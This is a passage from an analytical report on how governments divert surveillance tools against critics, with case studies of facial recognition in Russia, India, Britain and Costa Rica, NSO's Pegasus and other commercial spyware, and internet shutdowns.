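On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist being prosecuted for peaceful protest. Somebody posted pictures on the messaging platform Telegram. The metro police's anti-extremism unit found them the next day, and by 26 August it had Glukhin's name and address, although nothing in the pictures identified him. Police arrested him in the metro on 30 August. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

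In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether police had used facial recognition to identify Glukhin. Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology or to tell the person concerned, so he had no document to prove it. The judges accepted that police had used it, for several reasons. Police had identified him in under two days and never explained how. The Russian government did not deny the claim when the Court asked directly, and it defended the arrest by citing the decree on metro cameras. OVD-Info's research also showed that such cases were common.

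The judges then noted that Russian police may use the investigative power they had cited, "operational-search" work, only for criminal offences, and Glukhin's was an administrative one. Other laws gave the police some basis for what they did, but those laws let them process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings, however minor the offence, and did not limit whom they could target. The Court strongly doubted that these laws were adequate.

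The court decided the case on necessity. It held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that Glukhin had not harmed anyone or blocked anything. The judges unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

The Court also said that the fight against terrorism and organised crime depends largely on modern methods of identification, and that it was ruling only on Glukhin's case. Cocito (2024), in the paper *Glukhin v. Russia*, interprets the judgment as allowing police to use facial recognition to identify protesters only under detailed rules and with adequate safeguards. This falls short of a ban, but it matters to the other European states bound by the Court's rulings.

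It has not helped people in Moscow. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and it refuses to carry out rulings even on events before that date. Russian courts offer little help either. By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits over preventive detentions with OVD-Info's help. In every case OVD-Info knew of, the first court to hear the case had refused to find the detention illegal. In the protest cases Reuters examined, about 90% of 153 appeals against guilty outcomes failed, according to its graphic *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*.

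### India

India's government paid for Safe City projects in Delhi and several other large cities to make women safer, using a fund it had set up after the gang rape and murder of a student in Delhi in 2012. In June and July 2026, the projects' cameras filmed tens of thousands of students protesting at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site. The authorities had cancelled the results of a medical entrance exam because somebody had probably leaked the paper, and the students wanted the education minister to resign.

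*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026), by two journalists who covered the protests, describes AI-enabled Safe City cameras along the surrounding streets, a surveillance tower that recorded around the clock, and several drones. The police also had a van called Ikshana that used eight cameras to compare faces with police databases in real time.

The equipment was in place, but it is less certain how the police used it. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told the journalists that he saw police detaining students at a metro station after recognising them from footage by details such as their bags or the style of their masks. If he was right, officers were probably comparing pictures by eye, which needs cameras but no facial recognition. He could not be sure how the police chose people, though. Most police forces film large protests, so filming alone is weak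 evidence of diversion. Arrests of people who had only attended would be much stronger evidence.

An older case shows the change of purpose more clearly. Delhi Police acquired facial recognition software to trace missing children. In December 2019 The Indian Express reported that they had used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister, Narendra Modi, for people they had filmed at earlier protests.

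India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, according to *Delhi Police's AI surveillance network and why it's under scrutiny* (Kava and Karunakaran). In July 2026 a petition before the Delhi High Court challenged the surveillance at Jantar Mantar. By October the Delhi police were planning riot vans equipped with AI and a network of facial recognition cameras, according to *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026). These plans are consistent with the finding by Beraja and colleagues that governments buy more of this technology when there is unrest, although they found this only in autocracies and weak democracies.

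Whether India belongs in that group is disputed. In 2021 V-Dem reclassified it as an "electoral autocracy", a country that holds multiparty elections without enough freedom of speech and association for them to be fair. Freedom House lowered its rating from "Free" to "Partly Free" in the same year but still counted India as an electoral democracy. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give pressure on journalists and campaigners when the government can still lose elections. Modi's party lost its outright majority in 2024 and had to govern with allies.

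Delhi is evidence that elections don't prevent this kind of surveillance if India is classed as a democracy, but one more example of what the theory already predicts if it is classed as an autocracy. Looking at particular safeguards is safer than relying on the label. Journalists in Delhi could report on the cameras and citizens could take the police to court, neither of which has much effect in Moscow. But the Delhi police were already using the technology without a law that set limits.

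The demonstrations at the site lasted for weeks despite the surveillance, and Tharien kept attending although he "always felt watched". We can't tell how many students stayed at home because of the cameras.

### Britain

British police use live facial recognition to look for people whose photographs are on a watchlist. Typically they park a van with cameras on a busy street, and software compares each passing face with the list. Thirteen police forces now use such vans, according to the study that Bernard summarises. In August 2026 the transport police began a trial at Victoria station in London.

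South Wales Police used facial recognition at a protest as early as March 2018, when campaigners demonstrated outside an arms fair in Cardiff. One of them, Ed Bridges, took the force to court. He was not on its watchlist, so there is no sign that police were trying to identify him. But in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the use of the technology unlawful, largely because the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to put the cameras. The police tightened the rules and continued to use facial recognition.

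Since then local councils have started using facial recognition too, and its use has widened from finding wanted criminals to dealing with nuisance. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) reports that two councils in the north of England now scan faces in public places. North Tyneside has facial recognition on 193 cameras, many of them in housing blocks, and adds people to its watchlists at the request of the local police. The aims include detecting crime, finding vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity".

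Preston has facial recognition switched on in 130 cameras. The council says its only watchlist is on one indoor camera and consists of people banned from the town hall. That camera is in the centre where residents go for help with welfare benefits. It is not clear what facial recognition does on the other cameras, although Preston has a data-sharing agreement with the local police, who can view live feeds during an investigation.

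Neither council consulted the public first. Both give anti-social behaviour as a reason for the cameras, a term that can cover anything from violence to noise. This is close to a typical example of function creep, since each step was small and the equipment was often already there. New cameras often have facial recognition built in, and the buyer only has to turn it on, though some councils with such cameras have not.

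People in Britain have more ways to find out how facial recognition is used than people in Russia or Uganda. Liberty Investigates got the camera numbers through freedom of information requests. Three other councils had told a website that they were using facial recognition, but told Liberty Investigates that they were not. A committee of the Local Government Association has proposed guidance that would encourage councils to consult residents. Public scrutiny hasn't stopped the technology from spreading, however. Harlow council was hoping to start its own system in time for a town show, and Hammersmith and Fulham, in London, still plans live cameras at ten busy places. The government is in favour, and the policing minister, Sarah Jones, has called the technology the "biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching".

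Privacy International's harsher report, *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), includes Britain, along with Brazil and Israel, among its examples of the authoritarian use of facial recognition. The label describes how police use the technology, not whether it has helped a party hold on to power, and there is little reason to think it has in Britain. The Conservatives lost the 2024 election by a wide margin, and police went on expanding facial recognition under the Labour government that replaced them. But each new government inherits a larger network than the last one did.

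### Costa Rica

Costa Rica's case involved no cameras. The data unit that President Carlos Alvarado set up in 2018 drew little attention until February 2020, when the government published a decree giving the unit formal access to confidential records. A public outcry, a raid by prosecutors and hearings in the legislature followed within months.

The scandal was about collecting the data rather than using it on a particular opponent, so institutions may have acted before any diversion took place. The prosecutors mattered most because they could search the president's own offices without his permission, which prosecutors in Moscow would be very unlikely to do. But they moved only after the government had published the decree, and a president who had kept the unit informal might have kept it for longer.

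The unit was also easy to close because it was small and new, and nobody outside the president's office relied on it. Police forces use street cameras every day to find stolen cars and missing people, so a court or legislature that wanted to remove them would have to justify ending those searches. The check that worked well against Costa Rica's secret database might be much weaker against a popular camera network.

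### How the cases compare

| | Stated purpose | What the system can do | Early documented use on opponents | What restrained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Cutting violent crime | Recognise faces and check number plates | November 2020: police said cameras helped find some people arrested after protests | Almost nothing |
| Russia | Transport security and finding wanted people | Match faces live, in the street and the metro, against police lists | August 2019: the arrest of Glukhin, which the European Court of Human Rights examined | A European ruling that Russia ignores |
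| India | Women's safety; tracing missing children | Match faces live from a van; film streets around protests | December 2019: The Indian Express reported screening for known protesters | Press reports and a court petition, but no specific law |
| Britain | Finding people on watchlists, later anti-social behaviour | Match faces live from vans and council cameras | March 2018: scanning near a protest in Cardiff, which a protester challenged in court | A court ruling that tightened the rules, and freedom of information |
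| Costa Rica | Better policy | Combine confidential government records | None established | Prosecutors, the legislature and public anger |

In Russia, and in Delhi in 2019, police turned a crime-fighting tool on opponents by changing the list of people it searched for. This required no new cameras, and passers-by would not have noticed the change. That is probably why Britain's Court of Appeal cared so much about who could go on a watchlist. Limiting the number of cameras would not have protected Zharov, but keeping people with protest convictions off the wanted list might have, if anybody had been able to enforce such a rule.

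The cases also suggest that the same technology matters more to some governments than to others. Moscow's police used it to identify unknown people in a crowd and arrest them days later, which would have been very difficult by hand. Security forces in Kampala seem to have used it to add to a crackdown that would have happened anyway. Five cases can't isolate the reason for this difference, since Russia has more cameras than Uganda, better software, and passport photographs of most of its population.

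These cases don't show what proportion of governments misuse their cameras, because journalists go where there has been a crackdown or a leak. Carter and Carter cite a count of 700 cities in more than 100 countries that had Huawei safe city systems by 2019. Some of the cities that journalists haven't covered may have well-run systems. Others may have broken cameras, since some governments that imported these tools had difficulty putting them to use.

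Researchers have a similar problem. The study that Bernard summarises looked at six systems, including Moscow's and the British vans, and chose only ones with enough reliable information. Its researchers accept that they can't generalise from so few. Secrecy also hides cases. In *Prosecuted for Protesting*, Privacy International found that activists often could not learn whether or how the authorities had used surveillance technology on them, which made the evidence hard or impossible to challenge in court.

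A researcher could better measure the rate of abuse by choosing camera systems at random and finding out whom each one had searched for. This might be feasible in Britain, because councils have to answer information requests, but it would fail in Russia, where police do not have to record their searches. Abuse is therefore easiest to measure in countries where its rate is probably lowest.

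## Spyware sold for fighting crime and terrorism

Spyware offers the most direct test of whether governments divert surveillance technology from its stated purposes, because sellers publish what governments may use it for and a hacked phone often keeps traces that a laboratory can find later. By contrast, outsiders can rarely find out whom a city's cameras have searched for.

### What buyers agree to

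The best-documented seller is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose main product, Pegasus, copies data from phones. In its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023), the company says it licenses Pegasus only to government agencies it has vetted, and that Israel's defence ministry has to license each sale. Buyers promise to use it only against terrorism and serious crime, not to target people for their political opinions or for lawfully exercising their rights, and to get written approval from an independent authority.

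Under NSO's definitions, customers may treat incitement to violent overthrow as a threat to national security, but not embarrassment of the government, exposure of its wrongdoing or industrial unrest. Hacking a reporter to find out who leaked a corruption story is plainly a breach. But the definition of serious crime includes financial crime, so customers may be allowed to hack an opposition politician whom prosecutors accuse of fraud. A government that wants an excuse can open a fraud case first.

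To vet buyers, NSO gives each country a score out of 100, based on nine published indices of freedom, corruption and stability, and refuses to deal with those below 25. It says it has turned down about 10% of new opportunities since 2021 over human rights concerns. Yet a lawyer for the digital rights group Access Now points out in The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* that Israel has approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Rwanda.

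*Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) argues that Israel's spyware export licences follow its diplomatic interests. In 2022, for example, Israel stopped Ukraine from buying Pegasus and Estonia from using it on Russian targets, reportedly to avoid a confrontation with Russia. Israel also exempts EU members from the human rights assessment it normally requires, though Greece, Hungary and Spain have all had spyware scandals.

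### How NSO answers its critics

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) put allegations of misuse at less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. NSO had 60 customers in 40 countries at the time, and 56 in 31 countries by the end of 2023. Between 2021 and 2023 it received 39 reports of misuse, opened 19 investigations and cut off six customers, and it says the terminations cost it $57 million in revenue. By NSO's own judgement, about one customer in ten may have been misusing Pegasus systematically.

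NSO credits its compliance programme for a fall in the number of reports. Victims may also have stopped reporting, since NSO says confidentiality prevents it from telling them what it found or even whether a government is its customer. When Human Rights Watch (2022) sent evidence that somebody had used Pegasus against Lama Fakih, its Middle East director, NSO promised an initial assessment. Six months later, Human Rights Watch complained that NSO still had not explained the targeting. The company's January 2026 report gave no figures for customers, refusals or terminations, according to The Record.

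NSO's main defence is that it does not operate Pegasus and does not know whom its customers target. It can examine a log of each operator's activity, but only with the customer's permission. A lawsuit in the United States has made this defence harder to believe.

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO over the use of Pegasus against about 1,400 WhatsApp users in 2019. A federal court in California ruled in December 2024 that NSO had acted unlawfully, and in May 2025 a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages. According to legal documents described in Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a “momentous win”* (2025), NSO, rather than its customers, "installs and extracts" the data. NSO staff may never look at the targets' names, but if the company runs this part of the process, it could presumably check them.

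The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, later found the award excessive and reduced it to about $4 million, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The reduced award is about a fourteenth of what NSO says it lost by cutting off six customers. If those figures are right, a company that cared only about money would rather risk another such award than police its clients.

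### How investigators trace an infection

A phone keeps records of the programs it has run, and spyware operators sometimes fail to erase them all. Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty's Security Lab do most of the public work on these records. With the owner's permission, they copy the records and look for signs linked to a particular product in earlier cases, such as the name of a hidden program or the address of a server it contacted. When several signs match and their dates fit together, an innocent explanation is very unlikely. The laboratories have also checked some of each other's results.

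Finding no trace of spyware on a phone is much weaker evidence. Third Way's *What is Spyware and Why Should Policymakers Care?* explains that in 2021 a group of news organisations called the Pegasus Project obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected, and offered many of the people on it a forensic check. The Security Lab examined 67 phones and found signs of an infection or an attempt on 37. The results for the other 30 were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

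Identifying the government behind a spyware attack usually requires indirect evidence. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to state agencies, so an infection points to some government. Investigators look at which governments are customers, whom else the same operator hacked, and what the victims were doing. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) describes at least 226 attacks on staff of El Faro, an independent news outlet in El Salvador, between June 2020 and November 2021. The attacks became more frequent just before the outlet published major investigations. Citizen Lab had no conclusive technical proof of who was responsible, but it found that the operator worked almost entirely inside El Salvador, which made the Salvadoran government the obvious suspect.

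The method works less well when governments avoid the big sellers. Feldstein and Kot describe hackers who adapt free software from the internet. Because many unrelated groups use the same code, finding it on a phone reveals little about who put it there.

Evidence good enough for researchers may also fail in court. In 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the injunction, citing 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts and had links to NSO's servers. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton rejected the claim in October because WhatsApp had withheld too much detail. WhatsApp feared that publishing its methods would teach spyware companies to avoid them. Apple had dropped its case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

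### Mexico and Serbia

Mexico's Attorney General's Office held Pegasus contracts worth millions of dollars. By March 2019, Citizen Lab had counted 25 people in Mexico whom Pegasus operators had abusively targeted, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2019). They included eight journalists and the teenage son of one of them. The 25th was Griselda Triana, the widow of Javier Valdez, a journalist murdered in 2017. Other Mexican agencies also had Pegasus, so knowing that Mexico was a customer did not show which office had ordered an attack.

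In February 2025, Amnesty found that someone had targeted two journalists in Serbia with Pegasus. It was the third time in two years that Amnesty had found Pegasus used against Serbian civil society. Amnesty had also reported in December 2024 that Serbian police had unlocked the phones of journalists and activists with equipment from Cellebrite, an Israeli company, and installed Serbian-made spyware on some of the phones. Cellebrite's tools require an officer to have the phone in hand, so there is little doubt about which government was responsible in those cases.

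### Poland, Greece and Spain

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in 2022, after the Pegasus Project. Its rapporteur, the Dutch politician Sophie in 't Veld, reported that 22 agencies in at least 14 EU member states had acquired Pegasus. She accused national governments of "practicing omertà" because most had declined to cooperate. In 2026 Citizen Lab found that the phone of one committee member, Stelios Kouloglou, had been infected with Pegasus while he was investigating the spyware. The Hacker News' *NSO Group* reports that the attackers broke into the phone repeatedly.

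Citizen Lab found that an operator had used Pegasus to hack the Polish opposition politician Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019, while he was running his party's unsuccessful election campaign. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of the ruling Law and Justice party, later admitted that Poland had bought Pegasus but denied that it had used it against the opposition. If the government was responsible, this is a clear case of crime-fighting spyware being diverted to target a political rival.

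In Greece, operators used Predator, spyware made by Cytrox, on the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis. Feldstein and Kot attribute this to the Greek intelligence service. The government admitted that the service had tapped Androulakis's phone by conventional means but denied using Predator.

In Spain, researchers found that more than 65 people, many of them supporters of Catalan independence, had been targets or victims of spyware between 2017 and 2020. The head of Spain's intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that judges had approved the surveillance of 18 of them. Spanish law allows such hacking with a warrant, but the targets included elected politicians, and judges can only assess the reasons the service gives them.

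### Paragon in Italy and the United States

Paragon, another Israeli company, presented itself as a responsible alternative to NSO that sold only to democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. They included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site, and two founders of a group that rescues migrants at sea. The Italian parliament's intelligence committee concluded that the secret services had lawfully spied on the two rescuers in an investigation into illegal immigration, but found no evidence that the services had hacked Cancellato. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy and accused the authorities of refusing a technical check that could have shown whether the services had hacked him.

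Citizen Lab later confirmed infections on the phones of two more journalists, including a colleague of Cancellato's. Selling only to democracies did not prevent these cases, although it may be why a parliamentary committee could investigate them.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration suspended the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with a 2023 order restricting government use of commercial spyware. The Trump administration lifted the suspension in August 2025. In October 2026 Privacy International included ICE among its examples of the authoritarian use of spyware. The contract shows that ICE has acquired the tool, but whom the agency has targeted is mostly secret.

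### How many customers misuse spyware

*Global Inventory of Commercial Spyware & Digital Forensics* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists governments that bought spyware or phone-extraction tools like Cellebrite's between 2011 and 2023. It draws on press reports and the work of groups such as Citizen Lab. The list includes at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies. The world had about equal numbers of each at the time, so roughly half of all autocracies and a third of democracies are on the list.

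Feldstein and Kot conclude that autocracies are much more likely to buy these tools. That may be true of spyware, but it is doubtful for phone extraction tools, which over 2,000 American police agencies have bought. Their inventory probably undercounts democracies, since it omits Britain and France even though police in both countries extract data from phones.

For 33 of the 74 government buyers (45%), the inventory's short description reports surveillance of journalists, activists, political opponents or other critics. The 33 include half of the autocracies and 37% of the democracies. In Uganda, for example, intelligence officers reportedly got into Bobi Wine's messages.

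Four of the 33 entries (Angola, Kenya, Panama and South Africa) rest on accusations or unconfirmed reports, and without them the share is 39%. Another seven have vaguer descriptions, such as the "possible use against journalists" in Ghana. Adding those seven and Serbia to the 33 raises the share to 55%.

The choice of denominator matters even more:

| Which governments count as buyers | Buyers | Reported to have targeted critics | Share |
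|---|---|---|---|
| All in the Carnegie inventory | 74 | 33 | 45% |
| Autocracies in the inventory | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Democracies in the inventory | 30 | 11 | 37% |
| NSO customers in the inventory | 31 | 20 | 65% |
| NSO customer countries, by NSO's 2021 count | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Buyers of intrusion software, by Britain's 2026 estimate | About 100 | 30 | 30% |

The 65% figure for NSO is almost certainly too high, because governments that use Pegasus quietly are harder to discover, so the known customers are disproportionately those with scandals. The inventory lists only seven EU members as NSO customers, while in 't Veld counted at least 14. NSO's own count of 40 countries doesn't have this problem, but it covers only one point in time, while the inventory covers more than a decade and may include former customers. Some of the 20 governments also bought from NSO's competitors, and a few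 of the reported abuses involved the competitors' products instead.

The last row leaves out Belarus, Botswana and Myanmar, which appear in the inventory only as buyers of phone-extraction tools. If the British estimate and the reports of abuse are right, at least 30% of the governments that have bought commercial spyware have used it, or some other surveillance tool, against critics. This is a lower bound because some abusers may not have been caught. For example, the inventory listed Serbia as a buyer in 2023 but named no victims there. Two years later, Amnesty had three sets of findings of abuse in the country.

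The true share could be much higher than 30%, but nobody can say how much higher. Several of the other 70 governments are wealthy democracies with active courts and journalists, where long-running abuse would have a reasonable chance of coming to light, so it would be wrong to assume that all 70 are hiding abuse.

### What share of targets are critics

These percentages describe governments, so they don't show how many of the people hacked were critics. The leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers offers some evidence on that. Journalists matched more than 1,000 of the numbers to people, including 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists, at least 65 business executives and more than 600 politicians and officials. Journalists and activists made up about a quarter of the people identified, but only about 0.5% of the whole list. The first figure is probably too high, because reporters can match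 a number to another reporter more easily than to a drug dealer using a spare phone. The second is too low, because it leaves out any journalists and activists among the other 49,000 numbers. NSO also denies that the list was one of its customers' targets, and a number's presence on it doesn't prove that anyone hacked the phone.

NSO's figure of less than 0.5% has a different weakness. It counts allegations, and people who never learn of an infection don't make any. The figure would therefore be low whether customers behaved well or hid their abuses.

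In April 2024 Poland's justice minister, Adam Bodnar, reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The published figures do not separate criminal suspects from political targets.

The leaked list also bears on Svolik's theory that rulers need protection from their own side. Feldstein and Kot's entries for Hungary, India, Kazakhstan and Uganda all mention surveillance of government officials or other insiders, which fits the theory. The many politicians on the leaked list are weaker support than they seem, because they include at least ten prime ministers, three presidents and a king, who were more likely targeted by foreign governments than by their own. Spying on foreign officials is not domestic repression, though NSO's contracts forbid it too.

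### The case for spyware

NSO argues that encrypted messaging lets terrorists and criminals plan in safety, and that Pegasus lets police read their messages without weakening encryption for everybody. NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, made the crime-fighting argument in Washington in January 2023, as reported in Axios' *Spyware company NSO Group tries to makes its case in Washington* (2023).

NSO's best evidence is a set of statements from customers it does not name. One in western Europe said in May 2023 that Pegasus had given it access to the phones of Islamic State supporters who were setting up a terrorist cell, and that this had prevented attacks and led to earlier arrests. Another said it had used data from kidnappers' phones to decide when to intervene and free hostages. A third credited Pegasus with helping to arrest the leaders of a large drug trafficking organisation, and an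 earlier customer attributed over 50 drug arrests in one year to the spyware.

These accounts are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them because they don't identify a country, suspect or court case. NSO chose them, and its customers had an interest in keeping the product on the market. Even an accurate account would not show what would have happened without the spyware, since police might have found the kidnappers through an informer or by tracing their phones.

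NSO says secrecy keeps its customers' successes out of public view. A company or a government could still publish, without naming anyone, how many operations it had run, how many had led to charges and how often a court had refused permission, but NSO publishes no such figures.

Some support for this comes from sources other than NSO. Feldstein and Kot report that Dutch agencies used Pegasus to track down a crime suspect, that Germany's federal police bought it for selected terrorism and organised crime cases, and that Canada's national police used spyware in ten investigations between 2018 and 2020. So some governments seem to use spyware sparingly and for its stated purposes. It is not known how many attacks spyware has prevented.

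Governments have also supplied spyware as security aid. During Donald Trump's first term, the CIA bought Pegasus for Djibouti, reportedly to help it fight terrorism, and Djibouti used it for at least a year. Feldstein and Kot's inventory describes neither abuse of the spyware there nor its use against terrorists.

### What happened after exposure

In some countries, senior officials lost their jobs after revelations about spyware. The head of Greece's intelligence service and the prime minister's closest aide resigned in August 2022, but the ruling party won the next election comfortably, and in 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor cleared the state agencies of using Predator. Spain's government dismissed its intelligence chief in 2022. The head of Cyprus's intelligence service stepped down in 2015, when leaked documents from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team revealed that his agency was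 a customer.

The fullest investigation was in Poland, where Law and Justice lost power after the 2023 election and the new parliament set up a commission on Pegasus. The change of government seems to have made a proper investigation possible, since the new ministers controlled the files and had no reason to hide them. It is harder to say whether exposure of the spying brought the old government down. The spying had been publicly known since late 2021, but voters had many other complaints, including prices and the courts.

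There were few consequences elsewhere. In Mexico, nobody had been punished by the time CPJ wrote in 2019. El Faro's journalists sued NSO in California, partly to make it name the customer that had ordered the attacks. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, an appeals court revived it, and another judge dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, ruling that it did not belong in a Californian court. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* announces an appeal. Nearly five years after the last of the 226 attacks, the journalists still had not been officially told who was responsible.

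The companies have suffered more than most of their customers. The United States blacklisted NSO in 2021, which nearly bankrupted it, and the German company FinFisher became insolvent after police raids. The UN's human rights chief and Ní Aoláin have called for a moratorium on transfers of surveillance technology. But governments that bought from Hacking Team and FinFisher in the early 2010s later moved to NSO, Cytrox and others, and NSO is trying to recover. By November 2025 it had a new executive chairman who planned to use his ties to the Trump administration to improve its reputation in America, according to Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025).

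## Internet shutdowns and the reasons governments give

Outsiders can count internet shutdowns more accurately than hacked phones, because people notice when the internet goes off, while spyware works only if its target doesn't notice it. The government may refuse to explain a shutdown or may blame a broken cable, but when it does give a reason, outsiders can compare that reason with what was happening at the time.

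### How outsiders detect a shutdown

*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes three signals that IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, combines to detect outages. The first is the announcements that networks constantly send each other about which addresses they can reach. A network that stops announcing its addresses has probably gone offline. IODA also sends small test messages to addresses around the world and waits for replies. The third signal is stray traffic from infected or badly configured computers, which stops when a region loses its connection. Cloudflare Radar looks for sudden drops in the traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites. NetBlocks, an independent organisation, also monitors connectivity around the world.

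Any one of these signals can mislead. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that during the 2019 shutdown the share of Iran's address blocks announced to the world fell from 85% to 55%. In 2022 and 2026 the country's central gateway silently discarded traffic instead, and at least 80% of the blocks were still announced, so anyone watching only the announcements would have thought Iran was online. After each 2026 shutdown ended, internet-wide scans showed about 3.6 times as many computers in Iran as before, mostly because equipment at the gateway was sending fake replies from addresses with no computer behind them.

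Local shutdowns are harder to detect. Tools like IODA's can miss a disruption in one Iranian city because many users in Iran share an IP address, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). The Internet Society says that shutdowns in thinly populated areas, subtle slowdowns and blocks on a single app often go unconfirmed.

Measurements can't prove that an outage was deliberate. Cameroon lost much of its internet in October 2025, while officials were counting votes in a presidential election. The phone companies blamed a fault where an undersea cable comes ashore. Rosson and Anthonio count the outage as a shutdown, and they suspect tampering because service returned within a day. The Internet Society treats the cause as disputed.

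### What the yearly counts include

Access Now, which keeps the KeepItOn coalition's database, combines technical measurements with news reports, government orders and witness accounts. It recorded 78 shutdowns in 27 countries in 2016 (The Wire reports 28 countries) and 283 in 39 countries in 2023, later revised to 289. It counted 304 in 2024 and a record 313, in 52 countries, in 2025.

Better records explain some of this rise. Myanmar accounted for 95 of the 313 shutdowns recorded in 2025, and Access Now thinks its military has probably imposed hundreds more local shutdowns that nobody documented. India's figures are unusually complete because courts require officials to publish their orders. Taye's *Targeted, cut off, and left in the dark* attributed 121 of the 213 shutdowns in 2019 to India, whose total had fallen to 65 by 2025. Without India and Myanmar, the count still rose from about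 90 in 2019 to 153 in 2025. But Access Now has also been adding long-running social media blocks that it used to miss, so even this increase is probably overstated.

The yearly total also mixes very different events. The 2025 list includes Ukrainian hackers' attacks on Russian internet providers, Lithuania's block on two Russian social networks under EU sanctions, and the 14 hours when TikTok was unavailable in the United States. A platform block that lasts several years counts once in each year. Since 75 shutdowns continued from 2025 into 2026, the 2026 total will include at least 75 that began in earlier years.

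Access Now generally counts one decision as one shutdown, so repeated cuts during one exam season count as one shutdown. Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 involved 36 nationwide cuts and 16 in the Kurdistan region. The Internet Society, which counts differently, recorded 59 exam shutdowns worldwide that year, compared with Access Now's 11. The Internet Society's database lists 916 shutdowns from 2019 to 2025, and about 71% of them lasted a day or less.

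The total number of internet shutdowns is a poor measure of whether rulers increasingly use them against their opponents. Access Now's first published figures for shutdowns during protests were 63 in 2023, 74 in 2024 and 64 in 2025. The growth in the total came from armed conflict, with 103 shutdowns in 2024 and 125 in 2025. The Internet Society counted fewer protest shutdowns in 2024 (23) than in 2019 (49). Neither database shows a steady rise in protest shutdowns, though they remain common in both.

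### Stated reasons and actual circumstances

OHCHR's *Internet shutdowns* (2022), by the United Nations human rights office, has the best comparison of the reasons governments give with the circumstances of the shutdowns. It uses the coalition's records of 931 shutdowns between 2016 and 2021. Governments cited public safety for 189, national security for 150, and false news, hate speech or other harmful content for another 132. The official reason was unknown for 228.

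Almost half of these shutdowns came during protests or political crises, including 225 during public demonstrations, and shutdowns affected at least 52 elections. By contrast, 38 coincided with school exams.

The mismatch raises doubts about the official reasons but doesn't show that they were false. A riot can be both a protest and a danger to the public, so an official who cites public safety during one may mean it. OHCHR's figures also have no separate category for terrorism, so they can't show how often governments used it as a pretext.

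The timing of internet shutdowns is more revealing than the reasons governments give for them. Chad blocked social media for 472 days in 2018 and 2019, citing "security reasons", while its president, Idriss Déby, was pushing to stay in power until 2033. In July 2025, Angola cut the internet for at least three hours in response to planned protests over fuel prices.

The clearest link to counterterrorism is in Papua New Guinea. In March 2025 the police minister blocked Facebook for two days under a security law that the government had justified as a way to fight terrorism and cybercrime. He cited misinformation and pornography. The block coincided with the prime minister's scheduled court appearance in a corruption case. Whatever the motive, the government used the law beyond its original justification, a case of function creep that required no foreign equipment or aid.

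Many governments don't give a reason. Outside India, they acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests in 2025. Exams are the main case in which the stated reason is probably the real one, since the cuts follow the exam timetable. Syria's new government continued exam shutdowns after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. Even when the purpose is to stop cheating, a nationwide shutdown gives phone companies practice in obeying the order.

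### Violence when the network is off

*Pulling the Plug* (2015), by the political scientist Anita Gohdes, compared daily records of nationwide internet blackouts during the Syrian civil war with documented killings by government forces. Killings were significantly higher during blackouts, especially where the army was fighting armed opponents, which suggests that the government timed blackouts to support its offensives.

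Campaigners often argue that governments cut the internet to hide atrocities. Gohdes tested this in Syria by estimating how many killings were missing from every list of the dead, and found no sign that more went unrecorded during blackouts. This doesn't rule out concealment elsewhere, because Syria had unusually determined groups recording deaths. A government may also need to delay the news by only a few days.

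In *Repression Technology* (2020), Gohdes compared Syria's regions over time. She used software to classify killings as targeted or untargeted from written reports, counting a killing as targeted if the killers chose the victim as an individual or for a specific characteristic. A larger share of the killings was targeted where people had more internet access.

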